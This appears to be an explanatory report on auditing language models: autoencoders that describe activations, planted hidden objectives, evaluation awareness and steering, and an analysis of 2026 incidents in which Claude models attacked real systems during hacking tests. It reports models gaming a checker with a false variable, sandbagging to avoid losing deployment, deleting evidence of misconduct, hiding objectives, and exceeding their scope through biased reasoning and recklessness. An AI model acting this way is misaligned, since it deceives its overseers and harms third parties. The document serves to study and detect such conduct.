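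The researchers may not have needed the autoencoder to suspect faulty training data. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times. The autoencoder's descriptions still gave the researchers a reason to take this guess more seriously than others.

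### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders also confabulate, or produce false details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. The autoencoder also named a chronicle when given a text about Korean historical records that didn't mention it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

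Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input against the input itself. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

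The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points, and use other methods to check what they find. In one test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

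These patterns come from claims about the input, which anyone can check. They may not hold for the claims auditors care about most, which are about what the model is planning or suspects and can't be checked against any text.

### Does a readable description give the cause?

Like a probe's output, a description of an activation doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information. It is also less direct evidence than a simple probe, because the verbalizer is a capable language model and may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Steering with an edited description adds causal evidence, but only about the edited part, and the effect may come through a normally dormant pathway.

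Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions help identify causes that nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched for odd behaviour in models such as Gemma 3 27B, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The investigator traced the error to the names of the function's parameters, since renaming them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced it to 1 of 30 answers.

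The researchers turned these experiments into 1,294 questions about whether a particular edit would substantially change Gemma's behaviour. Another model estimated the probability that the answer was yes, either from the conversation alone or with a tool for reading Gemma's activations. One such tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows how well the estimates separated edits that substantially changed Gemma's behaviour from edits that didn't, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

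| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The autoencoder's text often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In a sample of 479 cases where the edit mattered, the descriptions Gemini read stated the causal link in only 3.

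Plausible descriptions could also mislead. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, because patching or steering could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against identifying causes by reading activations, but not against methods that change activations.

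### Auditing agents with the new tool

The natural language autoencoder did help agents find the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the original game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier audit. They trained the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the synthetic documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

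In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the verbalizer's descriptions at points along the answer, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had inherited what that model learned from the documents. Developers could also start a verbalizer from a copy of a real model.

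At least 85% of these audits still failed. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of ten succeeded, but someone who didn't know the objective would then have to recognise the right report among the ten. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded descriptions of particular preferences but not of reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

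The tool's value also depended on which training data the agent could search. It improved the results of agents that could search all of the data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the tool didn't help them. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later training stages because they expected the problem to come from there. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

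### Other auditing benchmarks

A test with one planted objective gives little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each model its behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either ordinary supervised training or KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confession.

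The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. When it had only a chat interface, its guesses included the right behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and it didn't look inside the audited model. Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects. This table shows the average differences from the chat-only auditor.

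| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Supervised | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The internal tools therefore helped only with the easiest group of models. Sometimes they provided useful evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same evidence.

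Other auditing games suggest that success also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. In *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), the auditors looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Using the models' outputs and probes for deception, they classified only one of five models correctly, and two after they could also fine-tune the models. Three of the five were harmless, so calling every model harmless would have been right three times.

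### From planted objectives to natural ones

Planting an objective can leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often makes a model represent its hidden behaviour even when the prompt is unrelated. An auditor can find the behaviour by looking for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the text. In their own examples, the cause was in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, so its presence in the activations wasn't unusual.

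The synthetic documents also help auditors because they teach the model a written description of its own objective, which a verbalizer can repeat. A model that gradually learned to exploit its reward model from scores alone might behave the same way without its behaviour ever becoming linked to the phrase "reward model bias". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, although they say this has not obviously limited their audits so far. In AuditBench, models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

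Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method matters. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often when triggered. This rules out the simplest reason one model might be easier to audit than another, which is that it shows its quirk more often.

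An activation oracle revealed the quirk in 41.1% of trials on average across the training methods. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards, and 16.3% when models learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. In these comparisons, the oracle could use differences between the quirky model and an earlier version without the quirk. Developers may have no such version of a frontier model.

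The original audit still has some value despite these results. Real systems are known to exploit errors in reward models, and a tool that can't find a planted objective is unlikely to find a subtler one. But a success rate from one model organism is a poor estimate of the rate for objectives that arise unplanned. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. Their most realistic method changed only one late stage of training, and they expect behaviours that a model acquires earlier to be even harder to detect.

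## Good behaviour under test: does the model behave because it is watched?

Good behaviour can mislead an auditor too. A model may refuse to falsify accounts in a safety test because it would refuse anywhere, or because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether the model writes it down or only represents it internally. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found low rates of deception, but could not rule out that these low rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune (2025).

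Whether a model behaves well because it is watched is a causal question. Let T be 1 if the model represents its situation as a test and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be a harmful action. A safety test measures how often Y happens on prompts where T may usually be 1. Developers want to know p(Y | do(T := 0)), the rate on the same prompts if the model didn't recognise them as tests. They can't get this rate by comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. A crude scenario might both reveal the test and make the right choice obvious, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

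### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an attempt to set T to 0 by steering. The researchers first had to find directions that might represent T. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an early version of the model, then used honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, to find features that had become more active by the end of training. The ten features whose activity had grown most included several for fake or fictional content. On one set of honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the growth there can't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

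They also compared models by exaggerating the difference between their logits:

amplified logit = new + α(new − old)

If a token's logit rose from 2 in the old model to 3 in the new one, amplifying with α = 1 raises it to 4. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made mentions of testing more frequent and often earlier. In one case, the amplified model's output included a remark that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it, while Sonnet 4.5's output did not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may sometimes represent a scenario as a test even when its output doesn't mention testing.

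The researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by subtracting each at every token. Ten were features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Mentions of testing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4, no steering |
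|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing much less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the selected ones. Mentions of testing fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions, so the effect depended on which directions were suppressed. The control is less conclusive for the four directions from paired prompts, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same strength.

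Even when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4. This comparison may understate the newer model's improvement, because Sonnet 4 was not steered and might also have misbehaved more if it had been. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that behaviour also improved in tests that the model could not have told apart from real use. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good results, but probably not most of them.

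The researchers also steered the model during longer audits run by another AI model. In one, they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, and Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while writing that this violated the stated policy. In most of the additional misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

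### What a change under steering can mean

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to delete files that showed its own misconduct. It refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal direction for being tested, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. They had set the model to always choose the most likely token, so the steering caused the difference, not chance. But to conclude that the model refused because it recognised a test, we need to know that the steering removed this recognition and nothing else.

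Steering may also have damaged the model. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas unsteered Claude models usually discuss this when they misbehave in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or put it in a state where it takes every available action without considering the ethics. The researchers excluded garbled answers, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. Steering can also push activations outside their usual range and so affect behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive.

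A direction can also have several meanings. The feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud", and many honeypots involve fraud. Suppressing this feature might therefore make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of a test. The comparison with random features doesn't rule this out, because those features are unrelated to both wrongdoing and tests. In the prohibited user data case, however, the model still recognised that it was breaking a rule.

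In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggests that a model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and that it might also do this in real use. If so, suppressing this check during testing would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Runs without steering also provide some evidence. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which occasionally misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activations of four awareness features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore affect behaviour in ordinary runs, but they explain little of its variation.

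Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. Editing text avoids pushing activations in an artificial direction, and because the results agree with those from steering, damage is a less likely explanation for both. But if a model recognises a test without writing that down, editing its reasoning can't remove the recognition.

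A steering experiment that finds no change in behaviour is also ambiguous. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 away from awareness that it was being tested, its rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. Anthropic then used an activation oracle to look for awareness in the blackmail scenario. After steering, the model almost never said it was being tested, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. The model may have refused to blackmail anyone because it still recognised the test.

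Researchers could test steering on models whose behaviour is known to depend on recognising a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several models to act differently when evaluated. Success on such models would show that steering can work, although a deliberately trained dependence may be easier to suppress than one that arose by itself.

### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being evaluated. They used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and had another model grade the descriptions. If any description clearly referred to an evaluation, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. The two highest rates here and the one for claude.ai come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

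| Transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal coding sessions at Anthropic | 4% |
| Users' conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never mentioned being tested. The 4% for internal sessions is 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench, some descriptions included the benchmark's name, but the model could recognise a well-known benchmark without behaving differently as a result.

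These percentages are the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that mentions evaluation, not the probability that the model believes it is being tested. If 1% of a response's tokens would produce such a description, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would count about 5% of transcripts as aware even if none were. In the blackmail scenario, the method missed some clear cases, detecting awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

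Researchers cannot correct the percentages against the truth, because they cannot observe what a model believes. The model's written reasoning may omit the belief. If researchers ask afterwards whether the conversation was a test, the model can reread everything and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached when it acted, and it may not answer honestly. The system that produces the descriptions also sometimes invents details.

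Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measurement changes when the belief should change. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering towards or away from awareness also moved the measurement as expected, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers added a direction representing testing to the same activations that the autoencoder then described. The results from the rewritten prompts and the low rates in real use give good reason to use the measurement for comparisons, but not as an absolute rate.

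### System cards up to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic repeated these measurements on later models. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it examined the model's turns in automated audits, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns, mostly not stated by the model, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, the rate of awareness was 0.3%. A probe for this awareness agreed only weakly with the autoencoder's descriptions, so the figures depend on which tool is used.

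Steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from awareness of being tested also made it moderately more misaligned, mainly by making it more willing to assist misuse. It still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

The researchers also found signs that the model was reasoning about how it would be graded. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added an unused variable, No_macro_used, set to True. The descriptions referred to misleading a checker, though the model never mentioned this. Anthropic did not test whether this unspoken reasoning caused the model to add the false variable.

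According to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentioned testing significantly more than earlier ones, and its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

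Later cards use a different measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results.

| Model | Date of release or system card | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
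|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require a connection to a choice.

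cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious omission, because a score of 6 already implies an effect on a choice, but the judge infers that effect from readouts. When Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readouts help to identify causes, they found no benefit. The increase from 32% to 43% is reasonable evidence that awareness is becoming more prominent in these audits. It doesn't show that 43% of the audits would have ended differently without it.

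Less is known about the internals of other companies' models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of spoken awareness Apollo has found. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It also took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

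### How much a clean result is worth

A test can provide much less evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model does nothing wrong on 100 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour on such prompts is below 3%. But suppose it recognised 80 of them as tests, and that recognition always prevents misbehaviour. Then only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehaviour in those situations is below 14%. If it recognised all 100, the result would provide no evidence about those situations.

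Steering can partly fill this gap. In Sonnet 4.5's honeypots, it raised the rate of misbehaviour to at most 8–9%, which makes it less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, since steering may leave some awareness in place or cause misbehaviour of its own. The result also applies only to the scenarios tested. The same steering had no effect on financial crimes, and in later models it mainly increased cooperation with misuse.

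In records of ordinary use, models rarely seem to suspect a test, but they also rarely get an opportunity to do serious harm. Anthropic therefore argues for more realistic high-stakes tests. Rewriting prompts can make a test more realistic without the side effects of steering. But it can also change the model's incentive to misbehave, so a developer would have to check that the model still faces the same choice.

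For now, a clean test result supports claims about how a model behaves in situations it perceives in the same way as the test, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden aims. The LessWrong post reports that reviewers answered "Uncertain" when asked whether they agreed that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, noting that honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them as artificial.

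## The 2026 Claude security incidents: explaining harmful actions after the fact

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target to find secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the models did.

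- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and extracted user data.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it looked for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

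### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In its first explanation, published on 30 July, Anthropic said the models had mostly believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. The models had repeatedly written this in their chains of thought, so Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

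This explanation implies that the models would not have attacked if they had believed the targets were real. But a strong tendency to finish the task could produce the same transcripts, by leading a model both to attack and to write that the attack is harmless. In that case the statement would not cause the attack, and correcting the statement might not stop it.

By 31 August, Anthropic leaned towards this second account. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two likely failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but leaves open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. Anthropic published its full assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. The company withdrew its July claim and conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed "based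 solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and to recklessness, in which they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's system. The model had tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. Anthropic examined this case only briefly, so the evidence below concerns the other three.

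### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Early in a run of almost 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that PyPI's registration page looked like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software. It then argued itself out of this concern. It did not recognise the certificates securing its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When real security scanners later installed the package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

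Reading a chain of thought is quick and can suggest hypotheses, but the chain of thought leaves things out and can mislead the reader. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

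To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, the researchers showed other copies of the model each tool output from the incident (what comes back when a model runs a command or opens a web page) by itself. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read only three outputs this way, about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The research model showed a smaller gap while it was investigating whether its internet was real. It read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a copy that saw each piece in isolation.

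This shows that the model could recognise real systems. The gap may not all be bias, though, because the copies had not spent hours in an exercise after being told that it had no internet access. Suppose a model given this information starts with a 1% probability that its internet is real, and each output it sees is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One such output raises the probability to only 4%, so attributing it to the simulation is reasonable. Five independent outputs raise it to 91%. A very good replica of the internet would produce all five, so they aren't fully independent. But Mythos 5 saw far more than five, and as it went on, it became less willing to acknowledge that its internet might be real.

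Anthropic measured that change by cutting the transcript off at many points and inserting a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, up to about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real impact. The figure fell to around 15% about 170 actions later, and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which a summary replaces a long transcript so that the model can continue. Since the situation had not changed, this jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on what the model had recently written.

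Other variations support the same conclusion. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

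The answers also depend on wording. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different response from a direct question about the real internet. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the researchers asked leading questions about who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not. A model that gives way under pressure would concede this regardless of what it had represented earlier. Like a probe, a follow-up question can show what the model can work out from its context, but not whether that information influenced its actions.

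### Resampling as causal evidence

Resampling tests influence directly. The researchers choose a point in the transcript, edit what the model has seen there, and let it continue from that point many times. They then compare the rates

p(Y | H, do(E := real)) and p(Y | H, do(E := simulated))

where H is the transcript up to that point, E is the edited evidence and Y is the harmful action. Repetition is necessary because one continuation shows only one of the things the model might have done. Like editing a model's written reasoning, this method changes only text and so avoids the side effects of steering.

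Anthropic edited Mythos 5's tool outputs just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. When the edits added signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. Adding signs of a simulation did not change this rate either. The July explanation predicted fewer attacks as the model became more willing to write that its targets were real, so this result is strong evidence against that explanation.

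However, when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model seems to have continued as long as it had any doubt that the host was real, which is reckless even if the doubt was sincere.

Anthropic also tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped only 40% of the time. The researchers call this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

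Resampling also weakened the most reassuring part of the July report. When the researchers reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original outcome was lucky. Recognition did contribute to the decision, because the rate fell to 0% when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. If every further block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

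When the instructions allowed that model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Anthropic had not offered the model this option in the original test. The result suggests that the impossible task contributed to the attack.

Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation, because it had explicitly written that its target was a real website with real users. As expected, a domain record showing that the company had existed for years made little difference. The model acted against the target in 69% of continuations without the record and 67% with it. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in almost all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. Permission affected this model's behaviour, but the model questioned ownership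 or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

These experiments have their own weaknesses. The edited transcripts still contain all the model's earlier actions, including harmful ones, which may encourage it to continue. In longer continuations, another Claude model makes up the tool outputs. An edit can also give the model an instruction as well as information. For example, the model might obey a note that access is forbidden even if it had never assumed that it had permission.

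Anthropic nonetheless says that it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and that it is less certain about resampling. This is hard to reconcile with July, when the chain of thought supported a conclusion that the company later withdrew. Anthropic also says that it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, which resampling provides, and the case against the July explanation rests mainly on these comparisons.

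### What the activations showed

None of this establishes whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as real while writing that they were simulated. To investigate, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text, and the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means that the network's state resembles those that usually precede "perhaps".

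| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Template lens: words of doubt, in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | Elevated at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Autoencoder: signs that the environment was real, in actions where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| Autoencoder: signs of rationalisation, in answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |
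| Autoencoder: the same signs, in answers where the research model said it would not attack a real target but then continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) |

For the first two measurements, the written text contained no matching words of doubt or realism, so the tools were not just repeating it. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one. For the last two measurements, the researchers counted an answer only if the sign appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five attempts.

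Anthropic says these results only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented, and there are good reasons for this caution. Natural language autoencoders invent details, and the word "real" is ambiguous. A "real" payment page might be one on the real internet, or just one that loaded and worked. The difference in the template lens is only 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic also reports no control for the 19%, so we can't tell how often the autoencoder would produce such a sign for a model in a simulation.

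Anthropic itself points out that the signs of rationalisation have an innocent reading. In these answers, the model was arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise the text. The researchers found no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the research model acknowledged a real target and stopped. But those answers contain no argument for continuing, so we would expect the same result if the innocent reading were correct. The comparison may also have been small. If it consisted only of the 15 other answers to that question, and signs occurred at a rate of 10 in 210, the researchers would see none at all about half the time.

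More fundamentally, both tools only read the activations. No one strengthened or suppressed the supposed representation of a real environment to see whether the attack stopped, so the evidence is correlational, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The evidence does agree with the follow-up answers about Mythos 5, which gives it some weight. In the research model's original reasoning, the tools found consistent signs of rationalisation in only one place, where the model had already worked out that it was on the real internet but kept looking for reasons to carry on. Elsewhere, they found no evidence that it was concealing doubts.

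### Three models and their successors

Although all three models attacked real systems in similar exercises, the experiments suggest different causes.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its targets | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Effect of evidence that they were real | None, unless unambiguous | Small, unless unambiguous | None |
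| What else stopped it | A recent reminder of the scope | An option to give up | A notice forbidding access |
| Main failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning, with some concern about harm | Recklessness about permission |

The table also shows why a single fix might not work. Telling Opus 4.7 that the internet was real would not have helped, because it already had that information.

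To estimate how general the behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs. Its successors did so much less often: 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Most older models scored between 21% and 39%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier, and its successors seem to have returned to roughly the earlier level.

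These percentages don't estimate how often the models would attack anyone in ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the exercises gave the models an impossible task. In every harmful run, the model had also written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true this time. A model that would stop at a real target could behave badly here because it recognised the simulation.

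### Searching the training for a cause

Explaining one attack does not explain why training produced a model that reasons this way. Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in the reinforcement learning of its recent models and found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2–4% of training episodes. The rate did not increase during training. For Mythos 5, it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% at the end, which suggests that training did not consistently reward the habit.

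One pattern resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks in which a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. The environments really were simulated, so training may have taught the model that this guess is usually right. Mythos 5 did this more often than most other recent models. But the behaviour was rare and became rarer as training went on, so it is weak evidence of what caused the incident.

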